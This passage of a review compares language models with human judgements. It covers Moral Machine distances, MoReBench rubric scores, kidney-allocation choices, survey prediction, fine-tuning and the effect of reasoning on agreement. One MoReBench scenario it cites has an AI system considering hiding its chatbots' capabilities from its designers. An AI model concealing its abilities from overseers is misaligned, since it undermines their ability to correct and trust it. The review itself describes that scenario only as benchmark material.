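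The nine AMCE values form a preference profile. Write m₁ to m₉ for the model's values and h₁ to h₉ for the human ones. The model's distance from people is then the Euclidean distance between the two profiles:

D = √ Σ (mₖ − hₖ)²

Takemoto first tried the experiment on four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) extended it to 52 in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*. Their rounded values for GPT-4 show the components of the distance.

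| Preference | People | GPT-4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Fit over unfit people | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

These six differences give a distance of √(5 × 0.3² + 0.4²), or about 0.78, and the other three factors can only add to it. On five of the six, GPT-4 leans the same way as people but more strongly. People spare humans over pets in about 80% of dilemmas, and GPT-4 does so in about 95%. Many individual people may be just as consistent as GPT-4, but the human profile averages over millions of people who disagree. Part of the distance therefore arises because the model doesn't reproduce human disagreement, rather than because its moral opinions differ.

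Ahmad and Takemoto found that commercial models, and open-weight models with more than 10 billion parameters, were relatively close to human preferences. Newer versions were not reliably closer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet moved towards human preferences between versions 3 and 3.5, while Claude Haiku moved away from them. Early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favored passengers, with an AMCE of −0.7 for sparing pedestrians, and a later version strongly favored pedestrians, with an AMCE of 0.7. Both are far from the human value of 0.1. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, had much the same profile as GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

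### Ten times the size for a fifth less distance

With 75 model configurations, from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, Takemoto could estimate how quickly the distance shrinks. The best-fitting curve was a power law, in which D is proportional to S^−0.10, where S is the number of parameters. Ten times the size multiplies the distance by

10^−0.10 ≈ 0.79

which is a cut of about 21%. To halve the distance, size must grow by a factor x for which x^−0.10 = ½, so

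x = 2^(1/0.10) = 2¹⁰ = 1,024

The increase in model size needed for each halving is very sensitive to the exponent. Takemoto reports the exponent to within ±0.01, so the required factor could be anywhere from about 550 to 2,200. The largest model tested is about 3,700 times the size of the smallest, so the models cover little more than one halving.

Size accounts for half of the variation in how closely models match human moral judgements (R² = 0.50), and the rest is large enough to matter when choosing a model. The typical scatter around Takemoto's fitted line is about as large as the effect of a tenfold change in size. If the scatter is normally distributed, the larger of two models that differ tenfold in size would be closer to human judgements roughly three times in four. The scatter looks smaller among the largest models.

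Random choice gives a baseline for judging how good these results are. A model that flipped a coin in every dilemma would have a profile of nine zeros, at a distance of about 1.1 or 1.2 from the human profile, calculated from rounded human values. Takemoto's fitted power law reaches that distance between 5 and 11 billion parameters, so smaller models are typically no closer to people than a coin-flipping model. At 1,000 billion parameters, the fitted distance falls to 0.71, so even the largest models have closed only about 35% to 40% of the gap between coin-flipping and the human profile.

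Takemoto also found that reasoning models are closer to people than other models of the same size, mainly among small models. In the regression, reasoning lowers the predicted log₁₀ D by 0.156 at one billion parameters, and this reduction shrinks by 0.057 with each tenfold increase in size. The first column below comes from Takemoto's simplest regression, which uses size alone, and the second is calculated from these two numbers.

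| Parameters | Fitted distance, all models | Change in distance for a reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.39 | −30% |
| 10 billion | 1.11 | −20% |
| 100 billion | 0.89 | −9% |
| 1,000 billion | 0.71 | +4% |

The advantage disappears at around 550 billion parameters, though the margins of error are wide and the true figure could be far from that. This pattern would fit the SIMBENCH results, where more reasoning made almost no difference to four models near the frontier. However, the pattern comes from comparing different models, so it cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

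The result about size has weaknesses too. Takemoto relied on published estimates for the size of commercial models. The Moral Machine's participants were mostly from Western countries, so a model could be close to their average and far from opinion elsewhere. Release date made no difference once the regression included size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which left little time for a trend to show. Most importantly, Takemoto did not use any reasoning benchmark, so the finding about size is only indirect evidence about benchmark scores.

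### Grading the argument instead of the verdict

MoReBench does include reasoning benchmarks, but its scores don't depend on what people would choose. Chiu and colleagues collected 1,000 moral scenarios. In some, a person wants advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In others, an AI system has to decide what to do, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

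For each scenario, an expert wrote a *rubric*, a list of at least 20 points that a good response should make or avoid, and another expert reviewed it. The 53 experts were mostly American or British, and about two-thirds had doctorates. They gave each point a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). In one scenario, an AI system considers hiding from its designers how capable its mental-health chatbots are. Taking into account the patients who would depend on the chatbots is worth +3. The full set of rubrics has 23,018 points.

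An LLM judge then decides whether a response makes each point. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is in effect the percentage of the total weight that the response handles correctly. Suppose a rubric has points worth +3, +2, +1 and −2, where the negative point is harmful. A response that makes the +3 and +1 points, misses the +2 point and avoids the −2 point gets 6 out of 8, or 75. Chiu and colleagues found that the judge agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

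Another check tested whether the rubrics favor one verdict. For 30 scenarios, some experts wrote high-quality arguments for one action, and others wrote equally careful arguments for the alternative. The two sets scored 53 and 55 on average, a difference that chance could easily explain. So a model that argues well can get a high score even when it recommends an action most people would reject.

Chiu and colleagues scored 14 reasoning models and compared the scores with Chatbot Arena ratings and three reasoning benchmarks: AIME 25 (mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam (difficult questions from many fields). The correlations ranged from −0.115 to 0.429 for the models' final responses and from −0.245 to 0.216 for their *thinking traces*, the steps before those responses. The final responses are the better guide because OpenAI and Google release only summaries of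 their models' traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scores 36 on its summarised trace and 74 on its response.

In *MoReBench*, a summary for the data company Scale AI, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) call the correlation with mathematics and coding negligible and conclude that moral reasoning is a distinct capability. Fourteen models are too few to show that. By the same approximation as for SIMBENCH, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.429 runs from −0.13 to 0.78, so the data are consistent with either no relationship or quite a strong one.

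Chiu and colleagues' correction for length is a further problem. Longer responses have more chances to make a point, so Chiu and colleagues also report a corrected score, which is the regular score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average number of characters in a response. But the average length of the final responses varies threefold between models, while the regular scores run only from 63 to 78, so the corrected score mostly reflects brevity. The two Claude models have the lowest regular scores of the 14 models and the highest corrected ones. Across all 14, the regular and corrected scores in the published table have a correlation of about −0.80, so no benchmark could correlate strongly and positively with both.

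The evidence on size is similarly mixed. On thinking traces, the largest model in a family never had the highest regular score. Handoko and colleagues suggest that a large model can do more of its reasoning internally, while a small one has to write out its steps, which a judge can then credit. On final responses, Chiu and colleagues report that the smallest models again lead in three families, Claude, GPT-oss and Qwen3, but their table supports this only for GPT-oss. The larger Claude model leads by 65.5 to 63.4, and the larger Qwen3 model by 77.6 to 75.4.

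### Why both results can hold

A model could do well on either test and badly on the other. If it picked each outcome exactly as often as the public does but never gave a reason, its distance on the Moral Machine would be zero, and it would score close to nothing on MoReBench. A model that set out every consideration an ethicist could want but always saved the passengers would do well on MoReBench and badly on the Moral Machine.

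Chiu and colleagues have some direct evidence that a model's values and the quality of its arguments vary independently. They separately measured how highly each of the 14 models ranks 16 kinds of value, and none of these rankings correlated significantly with the MoReBench score. With so few models, only strong correlations would have been significant.

The two studies also cover very different ranges of ability. Takemoto's smallest model has 0.27 billion parameters, while Chiu and colleagues tested only reasoning models that leading developers released in 2025. Range restriction may therefore explain part of the contrast, even if size helps with both tasks.

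The studies therefore conflict much less than they appear to. But neither correlates a reasoning benchmark with how closely models match people's moral choices. SIMBENCH comes closest, but it correlates MMLU-Pro scores with total SIMBENCH scores, not with scores on moral dilemmas alone.

### Do small models know less about morality?

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that MoReBench makes models look worse at moral reasoning than they are. The experts who wrote its rubrics had to list everything that matters in a scenario, but the models had to write an analysis, which can be good without mentioning every consideration. So Zhu and Lazar had each model write its own rubric for 100 of the scenarios, and the judge from MoReBench checked how much of the experts' rubric the model's rubric covered.

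| Model | Share of expert rubric covered by the model's rubric | Score of the model's ordinary response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

On average, the four small models score 15 points below the three large ones when writing an ordinary response, but only 3 points below when writing a rubric. Llama 3.1 8B covers more of the experts' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that small models recognise most of the relevant considerations and are weaker mainly at organising them into an argument.

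A less flattering explanation is that writing a rubric is an easy test. A long list of sensible, general points will cover much of any expert's list. A model with 3 billion parameters comes within 8 points of the best, so the task may not separate good moral reasoners from poor ones. Zhu and Lazar also found that points appearing only in the models' rubrics outnumbered those appearing only in the experts' by more than two to one. Nearly half of the models' extra points concerned framing and practical wisdom, such as presenting both sides fairly or suggesting concrete steps. On consequences and harms, the experts had slightly more extra points than the models. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some philosophers would not count advice on how to reason as a moral consideration.

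They also object to the wording of the experts' rubrics. The experts were asked to write points that most good responses would include, but GPT-5.4 rated many of the points as too specific to one line of argument. After a review by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Zhu and Lazar replaced 44% of the points with more general versions. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Small models gained as much as large ones. Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, reached 89.0, and GPT-5.4 reached 89.9.

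Broader criteria are easier to satisfy, so scores would have risen whether or not the original wording was at fault. Language models also decided which of the experts' criteria were too strict for language models, which could have biased the revision. GPT-5.4's decisions don't seem to have favored its own answers, since its score rose by only about a point more than the average.

Zhu and Lazar make a stronger argument when they point out that there is no human benchmark. Without knowing how people score on the same task, nobody can tell whether 60 or 70 is a poor result. The arguments that experts wrote to test the rubrics allow a rough comparison. They averaged 53 and 55, well below the models' average of 72 for final responses. However, the experts covered only 30 scenarios and wrote about 500 words each, while the models typically wrote more.

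The reply thus disputes how good the models are, but reasoning benchmarks still do not predict the scores well. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores within a point of GPT-5.4, a test on which GPT-5.4 does far better cannot explain the scores. The ordinary responses in the table show a large gap between leading models and older small ones, which supports the idea that ability matters over a wide enough range, but newer small models have largely closed that gap. Even with the experts' original wording, Qwen 3.5 scored 72.4 with 9 billion parameters and 71.4 with 397 billion.

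### Clear cases and contested ones

Average agreement can also hide the cases where a model and people disagree. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two patients who both needed the only available kidney, using scenarios from earlier studies of human participants. They tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, none of them among today's leading models.

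When one patient was better placed in every respect, over 90% of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. When considerations conflicted, people were divided, and most models often favored the patient fewer people chose. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and to how much the patient would work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list and obesity. A test made up mainly of clear cases would show high agreement despite this difference.

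Most models agreed with the majority of people when two patients differed only in age or only in how much they drank, but many combined these considerations differently. To test which took priority, Dickerson and colleagues used eight patient profiles, each young or old, a rare or frequent drinker, and healthy or with cancer in remission. People and models compared every pair. The 289 human participants generally prioritized age over drinking, but would pass over a young patient who drank frequently and had cancer in remission. Many models prioritized drinking. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or health. Only DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so reasoning training did not make it more flexible than DeepSeek-V3 here.

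Models were also far more uniform than people. In a set of 14 scenarios, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority choice. The models answered the whole set 60 times each and chose the minority option in 0.2% to 6.2% of answers, depending on the model. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across most scenarios and the models almost never did. Rewording the option, for example as a statement that both patients deserve the kidney, changed little.

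Training on people's decisions helped much more than increasing model size. Dickerson and colleagues tested whether models could predict held-back choices from 132 people. Before any extra training, Gemma 3 was right 54% of the time with 4 billion parameters and 56% with 27 billion, when guessing would give about 50%. After training on 3,960 human decisions, the two models reached 69% and 72%, and Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters reached 77%. A simple decision tree fitted to the same data reached 78%. The trained models also learned to choose a coin flip, but they missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which a person had been undecided.

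### Bigger models sound more principled

Larger models match people's choices more closely, but Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* that the reasons they give are, if anything, less like people's. The researchers asked 13 models about six well-known dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise or steal food, and used an LLM to sort the explanations by psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. People reason from punishment and self-interest at stages 1 and 2, from social expectations and rules at stages 3 and 4, and from abstract principles such as universal rights at stages 5 and 6.

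Larger models tended to give higher-stage explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.52 between size and average stage. Kasat and colleagues report this as significant at the 5% level, but with 13 models the usual two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.07. The effect is small in any case, with all the averages between 5.00 and 6.00. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, scores above one with 32 billion.

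A higher stage of moral reasoning does not mean closer agreement with people. By the estimates that Kasat and colleagues use, about half of adults' moral reasoning is at stage 4 and only a fifth is at stages 5 and 6, compared with 86% of the models' explanations. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.66. Nearly all models score above the typical adult, so a rise in stage with model size takes them further from human reasoning. The exact distance means little, because the human figures come from earlier research in which people did not answer the same questions or have their answers graded by the same judge. The judge may also score the models too high, because training with human feedback could have taught it to favor the same principled language it is grading. Kasat and colleagues tried three judges, which gave similar averages, but did not check any of them against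 human raters.

The researchers also found that the models' explanations fit their choices overall, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 (0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one). But some mid-sized models, including GPT-oss-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often combined principled explanations with choices that the researchers assigned to stages 3 or 4. The mismatch was smallest in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. How much this reveals depends on whether a choice has a stage at all, since people can make the same choice for different reasons. For example, someone can refuse to steal food because they fear prison or because they respect property as a universal right.

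Chiu and colleagues tested the link between reasons and choices more directly by replacing models' thinking traces with arguments written by experts. Models changed their choice in at most 10% of cases when the expert argued for the action they had already chosen, and in 81% to 92% of cases, depending on the model, when the expert argued for the other action. The reasoning in a trace can therefore determine the verdict, but this doesn't prove that the explanations models write themselves usually determine their choices.

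## When do smaller models match people better?

Smaller models sometimes match people's answers better than larger ones do, usually for one of two reasons. The larger model may exaggerate a pattern in people's answers, or researchers may have used human answers to train or correct the small model but not the large one. When researchers treat both models the same way, the larger one usually matches people better. At least one result, on how people interpret sentences with "if", doesn't fit either explanation.

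A small model can also get a higher agreement score than larger models without matching human judgement in any useful sense. This may happen by chance, since a study of dozens of models will often have a small one near the top. The small model may also give answers near the middle of the scale, which tend to be close to the human average whatever the question.

### Flagships that exaggerate

The largest comparison in which small models matched people better than flagships did concerns what people want from AI. In *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) asked 75 models and 376 US adults to rate the importance of 12 qualities in AI systems from 0 to 10. There were two qualities for each of six themes. One of the performance qualities, for example, was working reliably with few errors, and both agency qualities described an AI that chooses its own goals or purpose.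 Each model answered ten times.

The six theme averages form a profile. Lau and colleagues subtract each profile's own mean, so that rating everything highly costs a model nothing, and then compare it with the average human profile in two respects. *Shape* is the Pearson correlation r between the two profiles. *Distance* depends on the root-mean-square error (RMSE), a measure of the typical gap between corresponding ratings. The final score multiplies the two:

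fidelity = r × 1 / (1 + RMSE)

A perfect match scores 1. The figures below are averages over the ten runs, so multiplying the first two columns doesn't give exactly the third.

| Model | Shape, r | 1 / (1 + RMSE) | Fidelity | Points by which agency falls below the other themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.916 | 0.604 | 0.575 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.916 | 0.614 | 0.562 | 3.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.975 | 0.559 | 0.545 | 5.5 |
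| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.958 | 0.482 | 0.460 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.978 | 0.312 | 0.305 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.972 | 0.305 | 0.296 | 9.4 |
| Grok 4 | 0.983 | 0.291 | 0.286 | 10.0 |

People rated agency 3.5 points below the other themes on average. The gap was similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, but Grok 4 gave both agency qualities zero and the other ten qualities the maximum score in every run. The flagship models thus rank agency last, as people do, but by a much wider margin.

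GPT-5 and Grok 4 beat the two leaders on shape alone. But the overall result doesn't depend on finely tuned weights. GPT-5 would overtake GPT-3.5 Turbo only if the formula replaced r with something like r¹², and Grok 3 mini is ahead of GPT-5 on both parts of the formula.

Correlation with the human profile is a poor measure of shared priorities here, though, because almost any profile that puts agency far below everything else will correlate strongly with the human one. Grok 4 showed no preference among the other five themes, yet it has one of the highest correlations of the 75 models. Across those five themes, the models' average ratings and people's have a rank correlation of only 0.1, with people putting adaptability first and the models putting ethics first. Lau and colleagues report that most models reproduce the human ordering, but that agreement is mostly about agency.

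Agreement with people is also only loosely linked to model size. Many model sizes are unpublished, so Lau and colleagues grouped the models by name. Models with labels such as "mini", "Flash" or "Haiku" averaged 0.411, compared with 0.334 for premium models and 0.299 for reasoning models. Among models with published sizes, the trend is uneven. Mistral Small 3 scores 0.431 with 3 billion parameters and 0.336 with 14 billion, but Gemma 3 scores 0.469 with 4 billion, 0.302 with 12 billion and 0.468 with 27 billion.

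Random variation between runs can't explain the gap between the top and bottom models. The 95% interval for GPT-3.5 Turbo runs from 0.49 to 0.66, and GPT-5 hardly varied. But the gap depends heavily on two questions about AI autonomy, and developers may well have trained their models to take a firm position on that subject. The instructions also differed: the models answered "as an AI model" and the people "as an AI user". The result is therefore weak evidence that small models would agree more with people about jokes or moral dilemmas.

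The median participant didn't resemble the average person very closely either, scoring 0.317, well below GPT-3.5 Turbo and only just above GPT-5. Individual ratings of agency had a standard deviation of almost 3 points, so the average of 3.55 presumably lies between people who want no self-directed AI and people who consider it fairly important.

### How middling answers win

When people disagree, their average rating often falls near the middle of the scale, so a model can get close to it just by avoiding the ends. In this invented example, people rate four statements from 0 to 7. One model gives ratings near the ends of the scale, and the other stays near the middle.

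| Statement | People's average | Bold model | Middling model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 7 | 4 |
| Mean absolute error | | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| Rank correlation with people | | 1.00 | −0.45 |

The middling model has a lower error than the bold model, even though only the bold model puts the statements in the same order as people do.

The effect is easiest to see with squared errors. Write s_h for the standard deviation of the human averages across items, s_m for that of the model's answers, and r for the correlation between them. If the two sets have the same overall mean, then

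mean squared error = s_m² + s_h² − 2 r s_m s_h

A model that answers every item with the human mean has s_m = 0 and an error of s_h². A model with a correlation of 0.9 that spreads its answers twice as widely as people do has a larger error, 4s_h² + s_h² − 3.6s_h² = 1.4s_h². The error is smallest when s_m = r s_h, so the lower a model's correlation with human answers, the narrower the spread that minimizes its error.

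The value-priority study fits this pattern. Someone who gave all 12 qualities the same rating would have an RMSE of 1.33 after the means are subtracted, which is better than 59 of the 75 models. Lau and colleagues guard against this extreme case by multiplying by the correlation, but a model can still gain by moving its ratings part of the way towards the middle. Rescaling each profile to fit the human one as closely as possible would leave an error of s_h√(1 − r²), or about 0.31 for GPT-5 and 0.53 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. This correction would put GPT-5 ahead, so GPT-3.5 Turbo wins because of how it uses the scale.

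### A disagreement about "if"

Middling answers only partly explain a result from linguistics. In *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what readers take for granted in a sentence such as "If Jack is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit." Linguists have no agreed theory of how people decide how likely it is that Jack has a wetsuit, so people's ratings are the natural standard.

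The study has 90 such sentences, built from 30 possessions or relatives. Each of these 30 appears after a relevant condition (being a scuba diver), a somewhat relevant one (liking swimming) and an irrelevant one (liking coffee). The human ratings, from 0 to 7, come from 120 native English speakers, half of whom also saw a line of background, such as the city where the person lives. Four models rated every sentence once with the background and once without, after reasoning step by step.

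The last two columns below are average ratings over both versions. The human averages are calculated from the study's regression results.

| | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation, no background | Rank correlation, with background | Rating, relevant condition | Rating, irrelevant condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
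| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.32 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 1.34 | not significant | not significant | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.90 | not significant | 0.26 | 6.5 | 6.9 |

Error and rank correlation order the models differently. Llama has the lowest error, but Qwen ranks the sentences most like people do. Qwen and GPT-5 have nearly the same error, but only Qwen has a significant rank correlation. Gemini has by far the largest error, yet with background it follows the human order better than GPT-5 does.

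Llama's low error looks much like the middling effect. Its average rating is almost the same as people's, whereas Qwen and GPT-5 average about 1.1 points too high and Gemini about 1.8. When the sentences are grouped by relevance and by how common the possession is, the average human rating in every group is between 3.7 and 5.4. A model that always answered 5 would miss these averages by only about 0.4 points. Its error on individual sentences would be larger, but still lower than Llama's unless human ratings of sentences in the same group typically differed from the group's average by 0.7 points or more.

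The direction of the ratings is harder to dismiss. People were more confident that Jack has a wetsuit when they read that he was a diver than when they read an irrelevant detail. Both small models show this pattern and both large ones show the reverse, with and without background.

The large models' answers may even be the more logical ones. On one standard account, the sentence about Jack commits the speaker only to the claim that Jack has a wetsuit if he dives. "If Sara likes coffee, she will forget her wetsuit" makes little sense unless Sara has a wetsuit whether or not she likes coffee. A reader who trusts the speaker should then be more confident that Sara has a wetsuit than that Jack does. People seem to judge instead by how well the facts go together. Azin and colleagues take a less favorable view of GPT-5, which gave Jack and Sara the same rating of 6. They suspect that it relied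 on the word "his" or "her" without considering relevance.

Azin and colleagues also used an LLM judge to check the models' explanations against more than 50 yes-or-no criteria from linguistic theory. When given background, GPT-5 met 63% of the criteria and Gemini 61%, compared with 41% for Llama and 39% for Qwen. So the models whose explanations fitted the theory better were further from people's ratings. Azin and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist may partly measure how well a model words its explanation. Two linguistics students also agreed with the judge on only 79% of the decisions they reviewed.

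This is the best evidence here of a real difference in favor of small models, but it comes from two small and two large models on one kind of sentence. With 90 sentences, a correlation of 0.3 has a margin of error of about 0.2, so Qwen's lead over Llama could easily be chance.

### Training small models on people's answers

A small model can improve greatly through *fine-tuning*, further training on a particular set of examples. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained four models on 3,229 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. For each question and social group, training reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the group's actual answers and the probabilities the model gave the options.

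Suh and colleagues then tested the models on OpinionQA, which contains about 500 other Pew questions. The table shows the earth mover's distance between the models' answers and people's answers, averaged over 22 groups. A uniform guess scores 0.178. A random resample of the human respondents scores 0.031, which is about as close as a model could get.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
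|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, best prompt for most models | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |

After fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B matches people clearly better than the 70-billion-parameter model did without it. The larger model also improves with fine-tuning and remains the best, but size matters less. On 133 questions from a different survey, the General Social Survey, the larger model's lead over Llama 2 7B shrinks from 0.046 to 0.025.

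Luck and hedging can't explain these gains. All four models improved on both surveys. For Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning closed between 38% and 54% of the gap to the human resample in each of the 22 groups, and about 45% on average for age groups that were absent from the training data. The fine-tuned model also distinguished between groups. Its predictions for people with a given level of education were better when the prompt named that level or a similar one, a pattern the original model didn't show.

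Later work gives a less favorable picture of what small models learn. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, asked models to predict individual answers to the World Values Survey in 12 countries. Each prompt described a respondent's age, religion and general outlook in about 60 words. Ziaei first trained some models on 15 of the survey's questions, then tested all the models on the same six other questions. The best fine-tuned versions used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one answer over another. In the last column, 1 means a model's answers vary as much as people's do.

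| Model | Exact matches | Mean error, in scale points | Spread relative to people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 38.4% | 1.30 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, fine-tuned | 53.0% | 1.04 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 48.2% | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 49.7% | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Tulu 3 70B, fine-tuned | 57.9% | 0.78 | 0.50 |

The fine-tuned Qwen matches people's exact answers about as often as GPT-4o and more often than Claude Opus 4, but its mean error is larger than either model's because its wrong answers are further off. Always giving the most common answer to each question would match 52.6% of the time, so Qwen, at 53.0%, may have learned little more than to give popular answers. With only six test questions, these percentages also have margins of error of about 6 points either way. The larger Tulu model again benefits from the same training and does best, though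 its answers vary only half as much as people's, and in Nigeria only 11% as much.

Fine-tuning can make a model's answers more varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to three surveys. They divided the rate at which two of a model's answers to the same question matched by the rate at which two people's answers did. Before training, three of the models had a median ratio between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were too repetitive. With enough training data, all four came close to the human ratio of 1.

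The training method may explain part of the difference from Ziaei's result. Skobelev and colleagues used plain supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce recorded answers. When Ziaei used that method on Qwen, the spread fell by only 0.05, compared with 0.11 under preference optimization. A model can also match the variety in people's answers without matching the answers themselves. Two randomly chosen answers agree 52% of the time whether people split 60/40 or 40/60, so a model that favored the minority answer by the same margin would still get a perfect ratio.

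*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) uses 22 survey questions to test separately how well models predict people's average answers and how much people disagree. Two fine-tuned models ranked the questions' average answers no better than a model without that training, with rank correlations of 0.69 and 0.64 against 0.71. They were better at predicting which questions would divide people, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.43 against 0.31, although differences of this size on 22 questions could be due to chance. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on a small pilot sample gave balanced results on a survey about COVID-19 misinformation, but that the quality varied between subsamples.

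### Translating a model's ratings

An easier remedy is to correct the model's answers without changing the model. In *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) used up to 100 human-labelled examples per task to learn how a model's labels correspond to people's. They tested three models from the 2024 generation on 29 grading tasks, such as rating translations, summaries and the risk in medical questions.

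Each label becomes a row of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the chosen option. Z holds the model's rows and Y the human ones, and the method finds the matrix W that best turns Z into Y by least squares:

W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀY

Here λ is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. Because each row contains a single 1, the formula reduces to counting. The entry for model label k and human label j is n_kj / (n_k + λ), where n_k is how often the model gave label k and n_kj is how often a person gave label j to those items. The method then works as a lookup table, replacing each model label with the human label that has the largest entry, which is the one people gave most often to those items.

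In one medical task, the models tended to answer "non-serious" where a nurse had answered "not medical". Translating one label into the other raised agreement from 6–11% to 68–80%. Across all 29 tasks, the correction raised average agreement from 38% to 59% for Mixtral 8x7B and from 52% to 63% for Claude 3 Sonnet, narrowing the gap between them from 14 points to 4.

Van den Burg and colleagues conclude that smaller models can match much larger ones after this correction. This holds for many of the tasks, but Mixtral still trails by more than 2 points on 11 tasks. The largest remaining gap, 22 points, is on spotting missing steps in solutions to math word problems. A lookup table cannot help when a model gives the same label to complete and incomplete solutions.

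Some of the ties also mean little. When rating the fluency of summaries, the three models agreed with people less than 5% of the time before correction and between 79.7% and 80.2% afterwards. Such similar scores suggest that the lookup table was giving the most common human label almost every time, which would require no judgement from the model. The same may be true of the medical risk ratings, where all three models scored between 85.0% and 85.3% after correction.

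### Small models under equal conditions

Without special training or correction, small models usually do worse. Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the World Values Survey, and agreement rose with size except at 1.5 billion. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tests *pragmatic* reasoning, or working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Its smaller models generally correlated less with human judgements, while the best model in each family typically reached a correlation above 0.9. This contrasts with the result on "if" sentences, which also concern pragmatics, so small models have no general advantage in pragmatics.

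Larger models also come closer to people's ratings of meaning, according to *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026). But model size made no difference for emotion or causality when the comparison used patterns in people's brain activity.

The smallest models can do worse than a uniform guess, as some did on SIMBENCH. In the study by Suh and colleagues, Llama 2 7B barely beat a uniform guess before fine-tuning, and it did worse than one when the prompt described the group in the first person. A badly chosen prompt could also hurt a larger model. Llama 3 70B's score worsened from 0.138 to 0.209, which is worse than a uniform guess, when the prompt told it to answer as if it belonged to the group.

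Small models also differ more from one another, as Takemoto found in the Moral Machine comparison, so a small model is more likely to rank first by luck. If the scores of 20 small models vary by chance around their average, following a normal distribution, the best score will typically be about 1.9 standard deviations above average. Someone who picks a small model because it ranked first should test it again on new questions, where the part of its lead that came from luck will disappear.

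## Does thinking longer bring a model closer to people?

Thinking longer usually makes little difference to how closely a model matches people, and on some tasks it makes the match worse. When researchers switch on a model's thinking and keep everything else the same, its predictions of survey answers and its moral verdicts barely change. The match gets worse on tasks where people's usual answers depart from formal logic, and probably also on choices between gambles. But ordinary chat models predict disagreement among human raters better when the prompt asks them to reason step by step, and thinking helps some models recognise emotions.

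The strength of this evidence varies. Some comparisons turn thinking on and off in one model, others use two models that share only a base model, and the least controlled use models that share little more than a developer.

### One model, thinking on and off

Reasoning more changed models' SIMBENCH scores by less than 1.5 points, and it had a similarly small effect on predictions about individual people. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) compares real survey respondents' answers with predictions from three models, Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3. Thinking changed each model's accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

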